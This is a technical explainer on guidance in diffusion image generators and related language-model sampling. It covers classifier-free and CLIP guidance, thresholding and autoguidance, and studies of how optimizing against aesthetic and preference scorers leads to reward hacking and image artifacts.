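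Augustin and colleagues call the diffusion model "a strong prior for the creation of meaningful changes", but found that adding protection against adversarial examples helped. They had the classifier score 16 random crops of each image, with a little noise added to each, and averaged the results. Without this, the classifier's gradient for turning a house finch into a goldfinch was noisy and not focused on the bird. Cropping concentrated the gradient on the bird. Modest noise helped further, but too much made the gradient too coarse to use.

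Classifiers can also mislabel realistic images. In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues searched for images that CLIP confidently assigned to a class but a conventional ImageNet classifier did not. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each class name, and the search found pictures that matched the words but not the object. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", and stone bridges as "steel arch bridge". Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs online that CLIP mislabelled in the same ways. Even without an optimizer searching for errors, CLIP labelled 14% of the "viaduct" photographs in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges.

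## What happens when the guidance weight is raised?

Classifier guidance uses separate networks for the scorer and the prior. Classifier-free guidance, which nearly all large image generators use, builds the scorer from the prior's own predictions. Engineers can raise its weight in small steps while holding everything else fixed, so it shows most clearly what happens as a scorer gradually outweighs a prior.

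### A classifier made from two predictions

During training, developers hide the label or caption from the network some of the time, so that one network learns to denoise images both with and without it. Ho and Salimans found that hiding the label 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well and 50% worked worse. At each step of generation, the network makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

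guided = unconditional + w·(conditional − unconditional)

With w = 1, the sampler uses the ordinary conditional prediction. A larger w moves it past that prediction, further from the unconditional one. If the network predicts a brightness of 0.2 for a pixel without the caption and 0.3 with it, a weight of 5 gives 0.7 and a weight of 10 gives 1.2, which is out of range if the maximum is 1.

Applying Bayes' rule to the two predictions gives a classifier that rates an image by the ratio p(x|y)/p(x). An image rates highly as a "castle" if it is much more probable among castles than among images in general. The sampler's target, p(x)·p(y|x)^w, is therefore proportional to p(x|y)^w / p(x)^(w−1). When w is above 1, the unconditional probability is in the denominator, so lowering it raises the image's density under the target. If the unconditional model underestimates an image's probability, that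 density is too high.

### Quality and diversity across the range

Papers number the weight differently. Ho and Salimans write 0 for the unguided conditional model, and most later papers write 1. The figures below use the later numbering. These are the 2022 results for ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels, generated in 256 steps:

| Weight | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
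|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A small amount of guidance cuts FID by two thirds. At a weight of 2, FID is worse than with no guidance because the images are less varied than real ones, but the Inception Score keeps rising up to the highest weight tested. For 64-pixel images, FID was best at a weight of only 1.1. Ho and Salimans also noticed that strongly guided images have saturated colours.

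Text-to-image models show the same trade-off. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, which introduced Google's Imagen, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that raising the guidance weight made images match their captions better but look "highly saturated and unnatural". Imagen achieved a then-record FID of 7.27 on a standard set of captioned photographs, using a weight of 1.35 in the model that lays out the image and 8 in the model that enlarges it. In side-by-side comparisons, people judged Imagen's picture more realistic than the real photograph 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell them apart.

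Saharia and colleagues traced the saturation to predictions like the 1.2 above. Training images have pixel values between −1 and 1, but heavily guided predictions go outside this range. The network then denoises an image unlike any in its training data, the error feeds into the next step, and sometimes the process diverges.

### Why a little guidance helps

If the network had learned the distribution of castle images perfectly, a weight of 1 would be ideal and any guidance would do harm. Guidance improves real generators because their priors have errors.

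Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, attribute the errors to training, which heavily penalizes a model for giving a real image too little probability. The model therefore spreads its probability widely to cover everything. It has few examples of the rare images at the edges, and it produces broken pictures when it samples there. The unconditional model spreads its probability even more widely, because it must cover all classes at once and usually gets a small share of the training. One ImageNet model had an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without.

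The ratio of the two models' probabilities falls as an image moves away from the real data, because the conditional model's probability drops faster. Guidance moves samples toward a higher ratio, which pulls stray ones back toward well-learned images. Moderate guidance therefore corrects the prior as well as making the image fit the label better. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) describes another correction. Samplers start from the same generic noise for every class, which is slightly wrong for each, and moderate guidance can make up for this. In the paper's Gaussian example, too much guidance pushes samples into regions where real data are rare.

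### Why too much guidance distorts

Even with perfect networks, guidance at weights above 1 doesn't sample the tilted distribution. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, worked this out for a case simple enough to solve. Finished outputs are single numbers. Class A is a bell curve centred on 1, class B is a bell curve centred on −1, both have a standard deviation of 1, and they are equally common. For a sampler that adds no fresh noise and steers toward class A, each output x moves according to

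dx/ds = w − (w − 1)·tanh(s·x)

Here s runs from 0 to 1. At s = 0, x is pure noise drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and at s = 1 the output is finished. The function tanh is 0 when its input is 0 and approaches 1 as its input grows.

At w = 1 the speed is always 1, so every output moves right by 1 and the result is exactly class A. At w = 10 every output starts at a speed of 10, because early on the noise hides which class it belongs to and the classifier gives everything the same push. An output that starts at 0 passes the centre of class A soon after s = 0.1. By s = 0.3 it has reached 2.35, when a typical noisy member of class A would be near 0.3. The speed then falls as the classifier becomes confident, but it never drops below 1, so the output can't come back. Solving the equation numerically gives these results:

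| Weight | Tilted distribution: median (middle 68%) | Guided sampler: median (middle 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (0.00 to 2.00) | 1.00 (0.00 to 2.00) |
| 3 | 1.40 (0.64 to 2.25) | 1.96 (1.38 to 2.68) |
| 10 | 1.78 (1.17 to 2.52) | 3.56 (3.13 to 4.09) |

At weight 10, only about 1 in 190 genuine members of class A lies beyond the guided sampler's median. The tilted distribution hardly moves by comparison, because the classifier already gives class A a probability of 97% at 1.78, which leaves little room for an increase.

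Chidambaram and colleagues also studied classes that don't overlap. In that case the correct classifier is certain about every real image, so tilting changes nothing at any weight. The guided samples still pile up at the edge of their class that is furthest from the other class. The outputs become less varied and more extreme even though the scorer is correct and scores them all equally.

In real generators the network is also imperfect, and it is least reliable where data are rare. When the classes don't overlap, a heavily guided sample swings past the edge of its class, and accurate predictions then bring it back. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that a tiny average error, placed entirely in this rarely visited region, can leave the sample stranded outside the data. The proof shows only that such a failure is possible. In its construction, the two classes fill the intervals from −2 to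 −1 and from 1 to 2, and the stranded sample ends at ln(w)/32. The argument works only if that point lies past the far edge at 2, so the weight w must exceed e^64, a number with 28 digits. Their experiments are a better practical guide. On a synthetic example and on handwritten digits, the best-looking samples came from a weight of 4, the largest tested at which samples didn't noticeably swing out and back.

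The push to the edge probably depends on where a class sits relative to the others. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extended the analysis to many classes in many dimensions and found that the push happens only for "surface classes", those on the outside of the collection, which include both classes when there are only two on a line.

The most complete solution so far models the two networks differently. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, treat the unconditional model as a single broad bell curve and the conditional model as several clusters, since real unconditional models are so much cruder. They obtained an exact formula for the guided distribution, which has two parts:

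1. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the overall average by w. A cluster 3 units away moves to 12 at a weight of 4, which exaggerates whatever makes it distinctive.
2. The result is then concentrated around one point, the output that the sampler would produce from starting noise of exactly zero.

The second effect is limited because the concentrating factor never becomes narrower than the original spread of a cluster, however large the weight, so some variety survives. Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, with prompts whose images split about evenly between two options at a weight of 1, such as an animal facing left or right. As the weight rose, more of the images matched the option in the near-zero-noise image, but some still showed the other. They approximated the zero-noise image by removing only the coarse structure of the noise,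 because true zeros produced artefacts. A vision-language model sorted the images.

In the cases that Chidambaram and colleagues solved, the guided outputs are too extreme even though both networks are perfect, so a perfect prior would not remove the problem. Pfrommer and colleagues instead assume that the unconditional model represents its distribution poorly. They suggest that better unconditional models may make guidance less beneficial, which fits Karras and colleagues' explanation of why guidance works.

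### Remedies

The simplest fix is to bring out-of-range predictions back into range. Static thresholding clips every predicted pixel value to the range from −1 to 1. Saharia and colleagues found this essential at large weights because images could come out blank without it, but colours remained oversaturated. Their alternative, dynamic thresholding, picks a value s near the top of the predicted magnitudes in each image, clips values to the range from −s to s, and divides by s. If two pixels have predicted values of 1.6 and 2, and s is 2, static thresholding turns both into 1, while dynamic thresholding turns them into 0.8 and 1, preserving the detail. Saharia and colleagues reported that dynamic thresholding gave much better realism and caption matching, especially at very large weights.

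A second fix uses guidance only where it helps. In the two-class example most of the damage comes early, when the classifier can't yet tell one class from another but pushes at full strength anyway. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found the same in image generators. At high noise levels, guidance pushed all images for a prompt toward a few templates, and at low noise levels it made little difference. They turned it on only in the middle and searched for the best weight and range:

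| Model, 512-pixel ImageNet | FID, guidance throughout | FID, middle only | Best weight for FID, throughout → middle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S (small) | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.4 → 2.1 |
| EDM2-XXL (large) | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.2 → 2.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 1.5 → 2.5 |

For EDM2-XXL, guidance was on for only 6 of the 32 steps. The model also improved on a version of FID computed with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, with its distance falling from 33.09 to 29.16. This makes it less likely that guidance was merely exploiting the classifier behind ordinary FID. Most of the gain was in diversity, and precision barely changed.

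Karras and colleagues instead replaced the unconditional model with a smaller, less-trained version of the conditional one. Both models then receive the same label, so their difference mostly pushes images away from errors that the weaker model makes more strongly, rather than away from other classes. This method, autoguidance, reached an FID of 1.25 on 512-pixel ImageNet, compared with 1.40 for guidance applied only at middle noise levels.

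They also tested the explanation directly by deliberately damaging a good model. The original had an FID of 2.56. Randomly switching off 5% of its internal signals raised this to 4.98, and switching off 10% raised it to 15.00. Guiding the first damaged model with the second, at a weight of 2.25, brought the FID back to 2.55. This works when the two models share the same kind of error, so it can correct known weaknesses in a prior but is not a general defence. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) gets the weaker prediction by running the same network a second time with random signals switched off, which avoids training another model.

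Another approach, Angle Domain Guidance, rotates the prediction toward the condition instead of extrapolating along a straight line, so that a large weight doesn't also inflate the values.

All of these remedies change when or in which direction the weight acts. None of them makes an arbitrarily large weight safe.

### Guiding text one word at a time

A language model can be guided in the same way, because it gives a probability to every possible next word. The sampler adds a weighted signal to the logarithm of each word's probability, rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1, and draws a word. The signal can come from several kinds of model:

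- A classifier can estimate how likely the finished text is to have some property, such as being polite, given the words so far plus the candidate word.
- A reward model can rate each candidate continuation. Most reward models learned from complete responses, so half-finished sentences are as unfamiliar to them as noisy images are to an ordinary classifier.
- A contrast model supplies a second set of probabilities to move away from. It may be a weaker language model, or the same model without the prompt, which is classifier-free guidance for text.

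Word-level guidance also fails to sample from the tilted distribution, for a reason similar to the one for images. Tilting whole responses would weight each possible first word by the exponentiated rating, averaged over every way the response could continue. Guidance uses one estimate made from the unfinished text and rescales the probabilities separately at each word, so early word choices don't fully reflect the ratings of the responses they lead to.

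A contrast model has its own weak spot, which a small invented example shows. Suppose a language model considers three words. With the prompt, it gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.6, a word closely tied to the prompt 0.399, and an odd, out-of-place word 0.001. Without the prompt, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.00001, and the rest goes to words that the prompt rules out. Guided sampling then gives:

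| Weight | Ordinary word | Closely tied word | Odd word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 26.8% | 71.0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 67.2% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 16.8% | 82.8% |

At a weight of 2, the text follows the prompt more closely, as the developer intended, but is less varied. By 4 it has become nonsense, because the odd word is 100 times more probable with the prompt than without it. That ratio depends on the smallest probabilities, which a language model estimates from the fewest examples. If the model had given the odd word a probability of 0.001 both with and without the prompt, raising the weight would not have raised the word's score.

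A simple safeguard is to discard any word whose probability with the prompt is below some fraction of the most probable word's. A cutoff of 1% would remove the odd word at every weight. The prior then acts as a hard limit, however high the weight is. But the cutoff checks one word at a time, and a sequence of individually plausible words can still add up to a bad response.

### Plans that score well and fail

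The defender of the face analogy acknowledged that giving the reward model more weight in a diffusion planner produces trajectories that score higher but are less realistic. This is a more serious problem than an oversaturated picture, which is only ugly, because a robot has to carry out the plan.

Suppose a plan consists of one number, the speed of a robot arm. In the training data, speeds are normally distributed with a mean of 1 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the reward model adds one point for each extra metre per second. Guidance with weight λ then raises the mean by λ times the variance, or 0.04λ. At λ = 5 the mean is 1.2 metres per second, a speed common in the demonstrations. At λ = 25 it is 2 metres per second, five standard deviations above the training mean, where fewer than one demonstration in a million would lie. The reward model still adds points at the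 same rate, but neither it nor the generative model has data on whether the arm can hold its load at that speed.

Maximizing λ times the score, minus a penalty for distance from the demonstrations, gives the same speeds. Guo, Yuan and colleagues show more generally in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* that, under simplifying assumptions, gradient-guided diffusion solves an optimization problem in which the training data supply the penalty. They describe this as a basic limit on how far guidance can adapt a pre-trained model.

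Guo and colleagues also examined how guidance destroys structure. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible outputs. In a plan, for instance, each position has to follow from the previous position and action. The reward's gradient may not satisfy such constraints, so adding it directly to the denoising step can push a sample out of that part of the space. Their method instead takes the gradient through the network's prediction of the clean output. If the data lie on a flat subspace, the prediction lies there too, and they prove that the resulting guidance stays within it.

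Taking the gradient through the predicted clean plan protects against plans with impossible transitions, if the prior has learned the transitions accurately. It doesn't protect against a bad but possible plan that the reward model overrates. The training-free image guidance that Shen and colleagues studied also takes its gradient through the predicted clean image, and it still exploited an ordinary classifier.

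Guo and colleagues then train the generator on its own guided samples. If the objective is concave, meaning it has a single peak, repeated rounds reach its highest point within the subspace, because the penalty moves with the generator. If the objective is the true one, this improves on the training data. If it is a learned reward model, the highest point can be one of the model's errors, and by then the prior assigns high probability to similar plans.

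## What did CLIP produce with a weak prior, a strong prior and none?

From 2021 on, hobbyists and researchers used CLIP to steer many kinds of image generator, and sometimes used it without a generator. Because the scorer stayed much the same while the prior changed, their results are close to a controlled comparison of priors.

CLIP was trained on batches of real images with captions. Training raised each image's similarity to its own caption and lowered its similarity to the other captions in the batch. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so a caption whose similarity to an image is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times the probability. The training included no static, so nothing lowered the similarity between static and a caption it happened to match.

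### Changing pixels directly

The simplest method uses no prior and repeatedly adjusts each pixel to raise the image's similarity to a caption. Salvatore and colleagues used it to produce static that CLIP scored twice as high as real photographs. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from a gray image and optimized it to match the vector of a real photograph instead of a caption. Ordinary CLIP again produced only adversarial noise, but a CLIP trained to resist attacks produced recognizable reconstructions.

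### Searching inside a GAN

An optimizer can instead search over the numbers that a GAN takes as input and let the generator produce the pixels. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) did this with BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The optimizer started from a BigGAN picture of a dog and maximized its CLIP similarity to "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed the dog, in slightly different colours. BigGAN can generate a recoloured dog as easily as any other, and some recoloured dogs wrongly raise the CLIP score.

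Liu and colleagues then averaged the CLIP score over randomly altered copies of the image, much as Shen and colleagues later averaged ResNet-50's gradient. An error that depends on exact pixel values rarely persists across all the copies. With the averaged score, the same search turned the dog into a white cat. This search raised the plain CLIP score about as much as the first one had, so a cat would also have scored well in the first search, but the optimizer found an adversarial dog first.

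They also improved the search by drawing 10,000 random starting points, keeping the few with the highest averaged scores, and optimizing a mixture of them. To measure the match between images and captions, they had a retrieval model pick each image's caption out of 100 candidates. They ran this test once with CLIP and once with an older retrieval model:

| Images | Right caption picked, CLIP | Right caption picked, older model | FID |
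|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% | 6.09 |
| BigSleep (earlier search of BigGAN with CLIP) | 91.9% | 28.8% | 66.46 |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% | 21.89 |
| DM-GAN (trained on captioned images) | 65.5% | 91.9% | 27.34 |

BigSleep scores higher than real photographs on the test that uses CLIP and far lower on the test that uses the older model. DM-GAN shows the reverse, because GANs of its kind usually train against the older model. FuseDream nearly matches real photographs on the older model's test, which it didn't optimize for, so much of its gain is probably real. Its margin over photographs on the CLIP test is harder to believe. The table doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, since FuseDream also changed the search, but the dog example does.

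BigGAN also limited the images FuseDream could produce, even with a better score. For the prompt "a dog near a boat", FuseDream produced a boat with a sail that looked like a dog. Liu and colleagues got both objects into the picture only by optimizing two BigGAN images at once and pasting one onto the other.

*VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) used a generator that constrains the image less. VQGAN stores an image as a grid of vectors from a learned list, and a decoder turns the grid into a picture. VQGAN-CLIP adjusts the grid for 400 steps to bring the picture closer to the caption. The decoder has learned what patches of real images look like, but nothing in the search favours likely arrangements of patches over unlikely ones.

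Without further constraints the images tended to be unstructured. Averaging over random crops and alterations made them more coherent but left patches of unwanted texture. A penalty on large values in the grid helped with these patches. Of the alterations, random shifts, rotations and rescaling reduced clutter and duplicated objects, changes of perspective made the geometry more consistent, and added noise separated the foreground from the background.

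People rated how well the images matched twelve prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, against 2.7 for minDALL-E, an open generator trained on captioned images, and 3.3 for the better of two versions of a small OpenAI diffusion model. The other models' images were the best of five, while VQGAN-CLIP's were unselected. However, the raters were told to put a matching image above a better-looking one that didn't match, and Crowson and colleagues weren't aiming for photorealism. The ratings therefore show that a weak prior and an averaged CLIP score can produce what a prompt describes, which is easier than producing a convincing photograph. Another check that didn't depend on CLIP used images in the styles of six artists. Google's reverse image search always returned a real painting by the right artist as the closest match.

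### Diffusion guided by ordinary CLIP

A diffusion model is a stronger prior than a patch decoder because it corrects the whole image at every step. Crowson also wrote a popular program that guides a diffusion model with ordinary CLIP. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) reported in *GLIDE* that getting recognizable images this way typically takes random alterations and extra loss terms. They suspected that CLIP gave poor gradients because it had not been trained on the noisy, blurry images that appear partway through diffusion.

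To test this, they trained a CLIP model on noisy images and used it to guide an ImageNet diffusion model at 64 pixels. The diffusion model expected a class label, so they gave it a new random one at each step. A second model enlarged the result. Without the extra machinery, the images were as good as those from Crowson's program or better. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because they judged the samples by eye and the two pipelines used different diffusion models.

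### CLIP trained on noisy images

Guidance with noise-trained CLIP is classifier guidance that uses the similarity between the noisy image and the caption as the score. If CLIP's training worked perfectly, its scaled similarity would equal the logarithm of p(x|c)/p(x) for image x and caption c, plus a constant. Classifier-free guidance uses the same ratio but estimates it from the generator's two predictions instead of from CLIP.

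Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance on GLIDE, a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters that also receives the caption as an input. As they raised the guidance weights, classifier-free guidance gave the better trade-off between FID and Inception Score, and between precision and recall. But at the same FID, CLIP guidance reached much higher CLIP scores. They scored the images with a different CLIP model from the one used for guidance, though the two models shared some training data. They suspected that the CLIP-guided images were adversarial examples for the scoring model.

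They then asked people to compare pairs of images, collecting 1,000 comparisons for realism and 1,000 for match to the caption, with each method at the weight that people had preferred in earlier trials. They summarized the choices as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

| Guidance | Realism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

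A lead of d Elo points implies a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Classifier-free images would therefore beat CLIP-guided ones about 71% of the time on realism and 62% on match to the caption, the opposite of the CLIP score's ranking. CLIP guidance did improve the images, though the CLIP score overstated the improvement. CLIP-guided images would beat unguided ones about 69% of the time on match to the caption, but only 52% on realism. Nobody examined the images for hidden adversarial patterns, so we can only guess how the score went wrong.

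The ranking of the two guidance methods can reverse when the generator is weak. The small OpenAI model in Crowson and colleagues' ratings was a public version of GLIDE, trained on filtered data. With that model, CLIP guidance averaged 3.3 and classifier-free guidance 2.3, and CLIP guidance tied or won on all twelve prompts. Perhaps the small model had learned too little about what the prompts described for classifier-free guidance to work well, and CLIP supplied the missing information.

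OpenAI removed images of people before training the small model, which also created a rough version of an experiment that a LessWrong commenter had proposed, in which a classifier steers a diffusion model toward faces missing from its training data. On its own, the model produced no recognizable images of people, even when testers tried to get them. Guided by ordinary CLIP toward "a happy person", it produced face-like objects and some recognizable expressions. A public ImageNet diffusion model guided by the same CLIP often did better. The small model's results were better than complete failure but fell short of the good faces that the commenter doubted the method could produce. The test is imperfect because the filter could have missed up to 1% of the images of people, which might be a lot in a collection of several hundred million.

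### Optimizing the starting noise

Training-free guidance scores the diffusion model's one-step estimate of the clean image, which can look very different from the final image. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) introduced DOODL, a method that scores the finished image instead. Like DiG-IN, DOODL backpropagates the score through the whole generation process, but it adjusts only the starting noise.

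Storing all the intermediate values for a 50-step generation would take almost a terabyte of memory. Wallace and colleagues used a sampler that can run exactly in reverse, so the computer can recalculate the values as needed.

After each update, DOODL rescales the noise to its original length, so the search stays on the shell where typical noise lies. This constraint is useful but loose, because a list of all ones has almost the same length even though random sampling would never produce it.

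Wallace and colleagues compared DOODL with guidance from the one-step guess, using one CLIP model to guide and another, OpenAI's, to score. On two sets of difficult prompts, DOODL raised the CLIP score by 3.1% and 2.6%. This time human ratings improved too. On the stranger set, the share of images that raters judged to match the prompt was 6% higher than with one-step guidance and 11.3% higher than with no CLIP guidance.

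DOODL also did better with subjects that Stable Diffusion barely knows. Guided by classifiers for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft types, it lowered FID by 3.2%, 5.3% and 0.4%, while one-step guidance raised it by 6.1%, 0.3% and 13.7%. A harder test was to put a particular dog from a photograph into a new scene. Raters accepted 14% of DOODL's images, 1% of those from one-step guidance and 2% of those from the unguided model.

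DOODL and one-step guidance used the same generator and an ordinary scorer, so some of the failures of one-step guidance probably came from rating the wrong image rather than from a weak prior. DOODL also averages the rating over 16 crops of each image, and the crops and the rescaling may account for part of its gain. Wallace and colleagues also used DOODL to raise aesthetic scores.

### Several resolutions at once, with no generator

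Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, went back to optimizing an image directly against CLIP, and got pictures instead of static. Their method builds the image from layers of different resolution:

image = ½ + ½·tanh(P₁ + … + P₂₂₄)

P₁ is a single colour for the whole picture, and P₂₂₄ has one value per pixel. The method enlarges all the layers to 224 by 224 before adding them. The tanh keeps the brightness between 0 and 1. The optimizer adjusts all the layers at once for 100 steps, using the average gradient from 32 randomly shifted copies of the image with added noise. Fort and Whitaker also averaged over three CLIP models, but found one was enough.

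They have no complete theory of why this works, but part of the reason is the size of the gradients. In a layer of 14 by 14 cells, each cell controls a block of 256 pixels, and its gradient is roughly the sum of the pixels' gradients. If each pixel's gradient has size g, the cell's gradient is 256g when they all have the same sign and about 16g when their signs are random. In the pixel layer, each gradient is g. Broad changes that consistently raise CLIP's score therefore grow much faster than fine static.

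Like natural photographs, the finished images have a power spectrum close to 1/f², where f is spatial frequency. Random static has a flat spectrum. When Fort and Whitaker removed the layers but kept the shifts, noise and three models, the image had some structure but wasn't coherent. When they optimized pixels with none of these, they got the usual adversarial pattern.

This weakens one argument for learned priors, that only a generator can keep CLIP from producing static. Simple assumptions about images also prevent much of the static, and Fort and Whitaker weren't the first to try them. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) penalized differences between neighbouring pixels and raised the resolution from 64 pixels to 224 during optimization. Deep Daze, an earlier program described in *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026),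 represented the picture as a small neural network and optimized its parameters.

It is harder to say how close these methods come to a learned prior, because Fort and Whitaker show samples, such as four different volcanic eruptions, but report no human ratings or FID. They say that quality varies between runs and prompts, and that some CLIP models made very poor generators for no obvious reason. The pixel layer can represent any image, including adversarial static, so protection against such images depends on how the search moves and on stopping after 100 steps.

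A hand-built prior also covers only the faults its designers foresaw. Pictures are smoother than static, but no comparably simple rule separates a correct essay from a fluent wrong one. Even for images, Fort and Whitaker had to add corrections. CLIP rates an image highly if the requested words are written in it, so they also pushed the image away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". A learned prior might not remove this exploit, because ordinary photographs often contain writing.

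## Does the protection hold when a generator is optimized for an aesthetic score?

An aesthetic score is a learned scorer's estimate of how attractive an image looks. Developers use these scores to choose training images and tune generators toward pictures that people like. An optimizer can raise the score by changing the generator itself, choosing its inputs, or drawing many images and keeping the highest-scoring one. Each method preserves the generator's prior to a different degree.

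### How an aesthetic predictor works

The best-known aesthetic predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes large image datasets. Christoph Schuhmann released it in 2022. CLIP turns the image into a list of 768 numbers, and a small neural network predicts a rating from that list. The network was trained on images that people had rated from 1 to 10.

The aesthetic predictor does not receive the prompt, so a beautiful picture scores well even if it shows the wrong thing. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows an image that an optimizer made for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", which has a high aesthetic score but does not contain a fly.

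The predictor also misses faults that people notice. For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images. In each pair, people had judged one image sound and the other spoiled by artifacts, such as misshapen objects. The predictor gave the spoiled image the higher score in 118 pairs, or 58%. Random guessing would do this badly only about 1% of the time, so the predictor seems to prefer spoiled images slightly. HPS (Human Preference Score), a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images, was wrong in 94 pairs. ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers on this test, was wrong in 62.

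### What still ties the output to the prior

Each denoising step is a draw from a bell curve, so we can calculate the probability of any sequence of draws. DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method from 2023, scores the finished images and adjusts the generator's weights to make the draws behind high-scoring images more probable. It needs only the scores, so the scorer can be any program, even one that measures file size. Flow-GRPO (2025) applied reinforcement learning to flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and used in many recent generators, and it includes a KL penalty.

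DRaFT, also from 2023, instead backpropagates the score through the denoising steps into the weights. The gradient carries much more information than a single rating, but adversarial attacks follow the same gradient. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier team's hypothesis that training on it makes reward hacking more likely.

Under both approaches, training changes the prior. In classifier guidance, the original diffusion model corrects the image at every step, but here it is only the starting point for training. Without a penalty, the output stays near the prior only because training is short or the updates are small.

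Methods such as DOODL freeze the generator's weights and optimize the starting noise. Some methods also adjust the noise that the sampler adds at later steps. The generator still produces every image, but it learned to make realistic images only from noise that looks random.

Best-of-n sampling searches over samples without changing the weights or the noise, so every image it returns is an ordinary sample from the prior. It stays closer to the prior than the other methods do, and the distance grows only slowly with n.

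### What happens when training changes the weights

Hong and colleagues ran the most systematic study of reward hacking in image generators so far. They tuned Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. Each run used reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps with a different scorer: an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, a multimodal language model that judges the match to the prompt, HPS, or HPS and the detector together. They tracked the aesthetic predictor's score along with several others, but didn't train on it.

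Each run improved mainly on scorers similar to the one it was trained on. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector's score and the match to the prompt. Training on the detector or the language model did roughly the opposite. The HPS run's measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

The images changed in ways that fit each scorer. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and training on the detector produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. Every run also produced artifacts such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

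To reduce the artifacts, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward. It asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward preferred the sound image in about 80% of the test pairs, and adding it to the HPS runs gave these results, as rated by OpenAI's GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1:

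| Model | Training scorer | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPS improved the small model on every measure, including realism. It made the larger model's images prettier but less realistic. A weak generator can improve a lot before further gains in score require exploiting the scorer, while a stronger one reaches that point sooner.

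The table also suggests that tuning didn't create all the artifacts. The untuned small model had the lowest realism rating, and Hong and colleagues found that none of the ordinary scorers raised the ArtifactReward score much during training. So part of the problem is that optimizing for the scorers didn't remove faults the prior already had, such as misshapen rackets, and staying close to the prior doesn't fix them.

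The shift from real to false gains is easier to see step by step. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with reward gradients through the last two denoising steps. In one run they trained on CLIP alone and tracked three other scorers. ICT measures mostly how well the image matches the text, and HPS and HP measure human preference. The table shows each score's change from the original model:

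| Scorer | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (trained on) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

At step 200, the CLIP score had risen by almost half its eventual gain, while the preference scores had barely moved. After that, the preference scores fell as the CLIP score kept rising.

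Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, also saw no early sign of exploitation. They built a scorer from the diffusion model inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. Like the classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol used for guidance, it learned from noisy images. A version trained only on clean images predicted human choices less accurately, averaging 64.9% over four test sets against 71.5%. When they tuned the generator against this scorer for 150 steps, the scorer's rating rose, and so did the rating from PickScore, a separate preference scorer they had not used in training.

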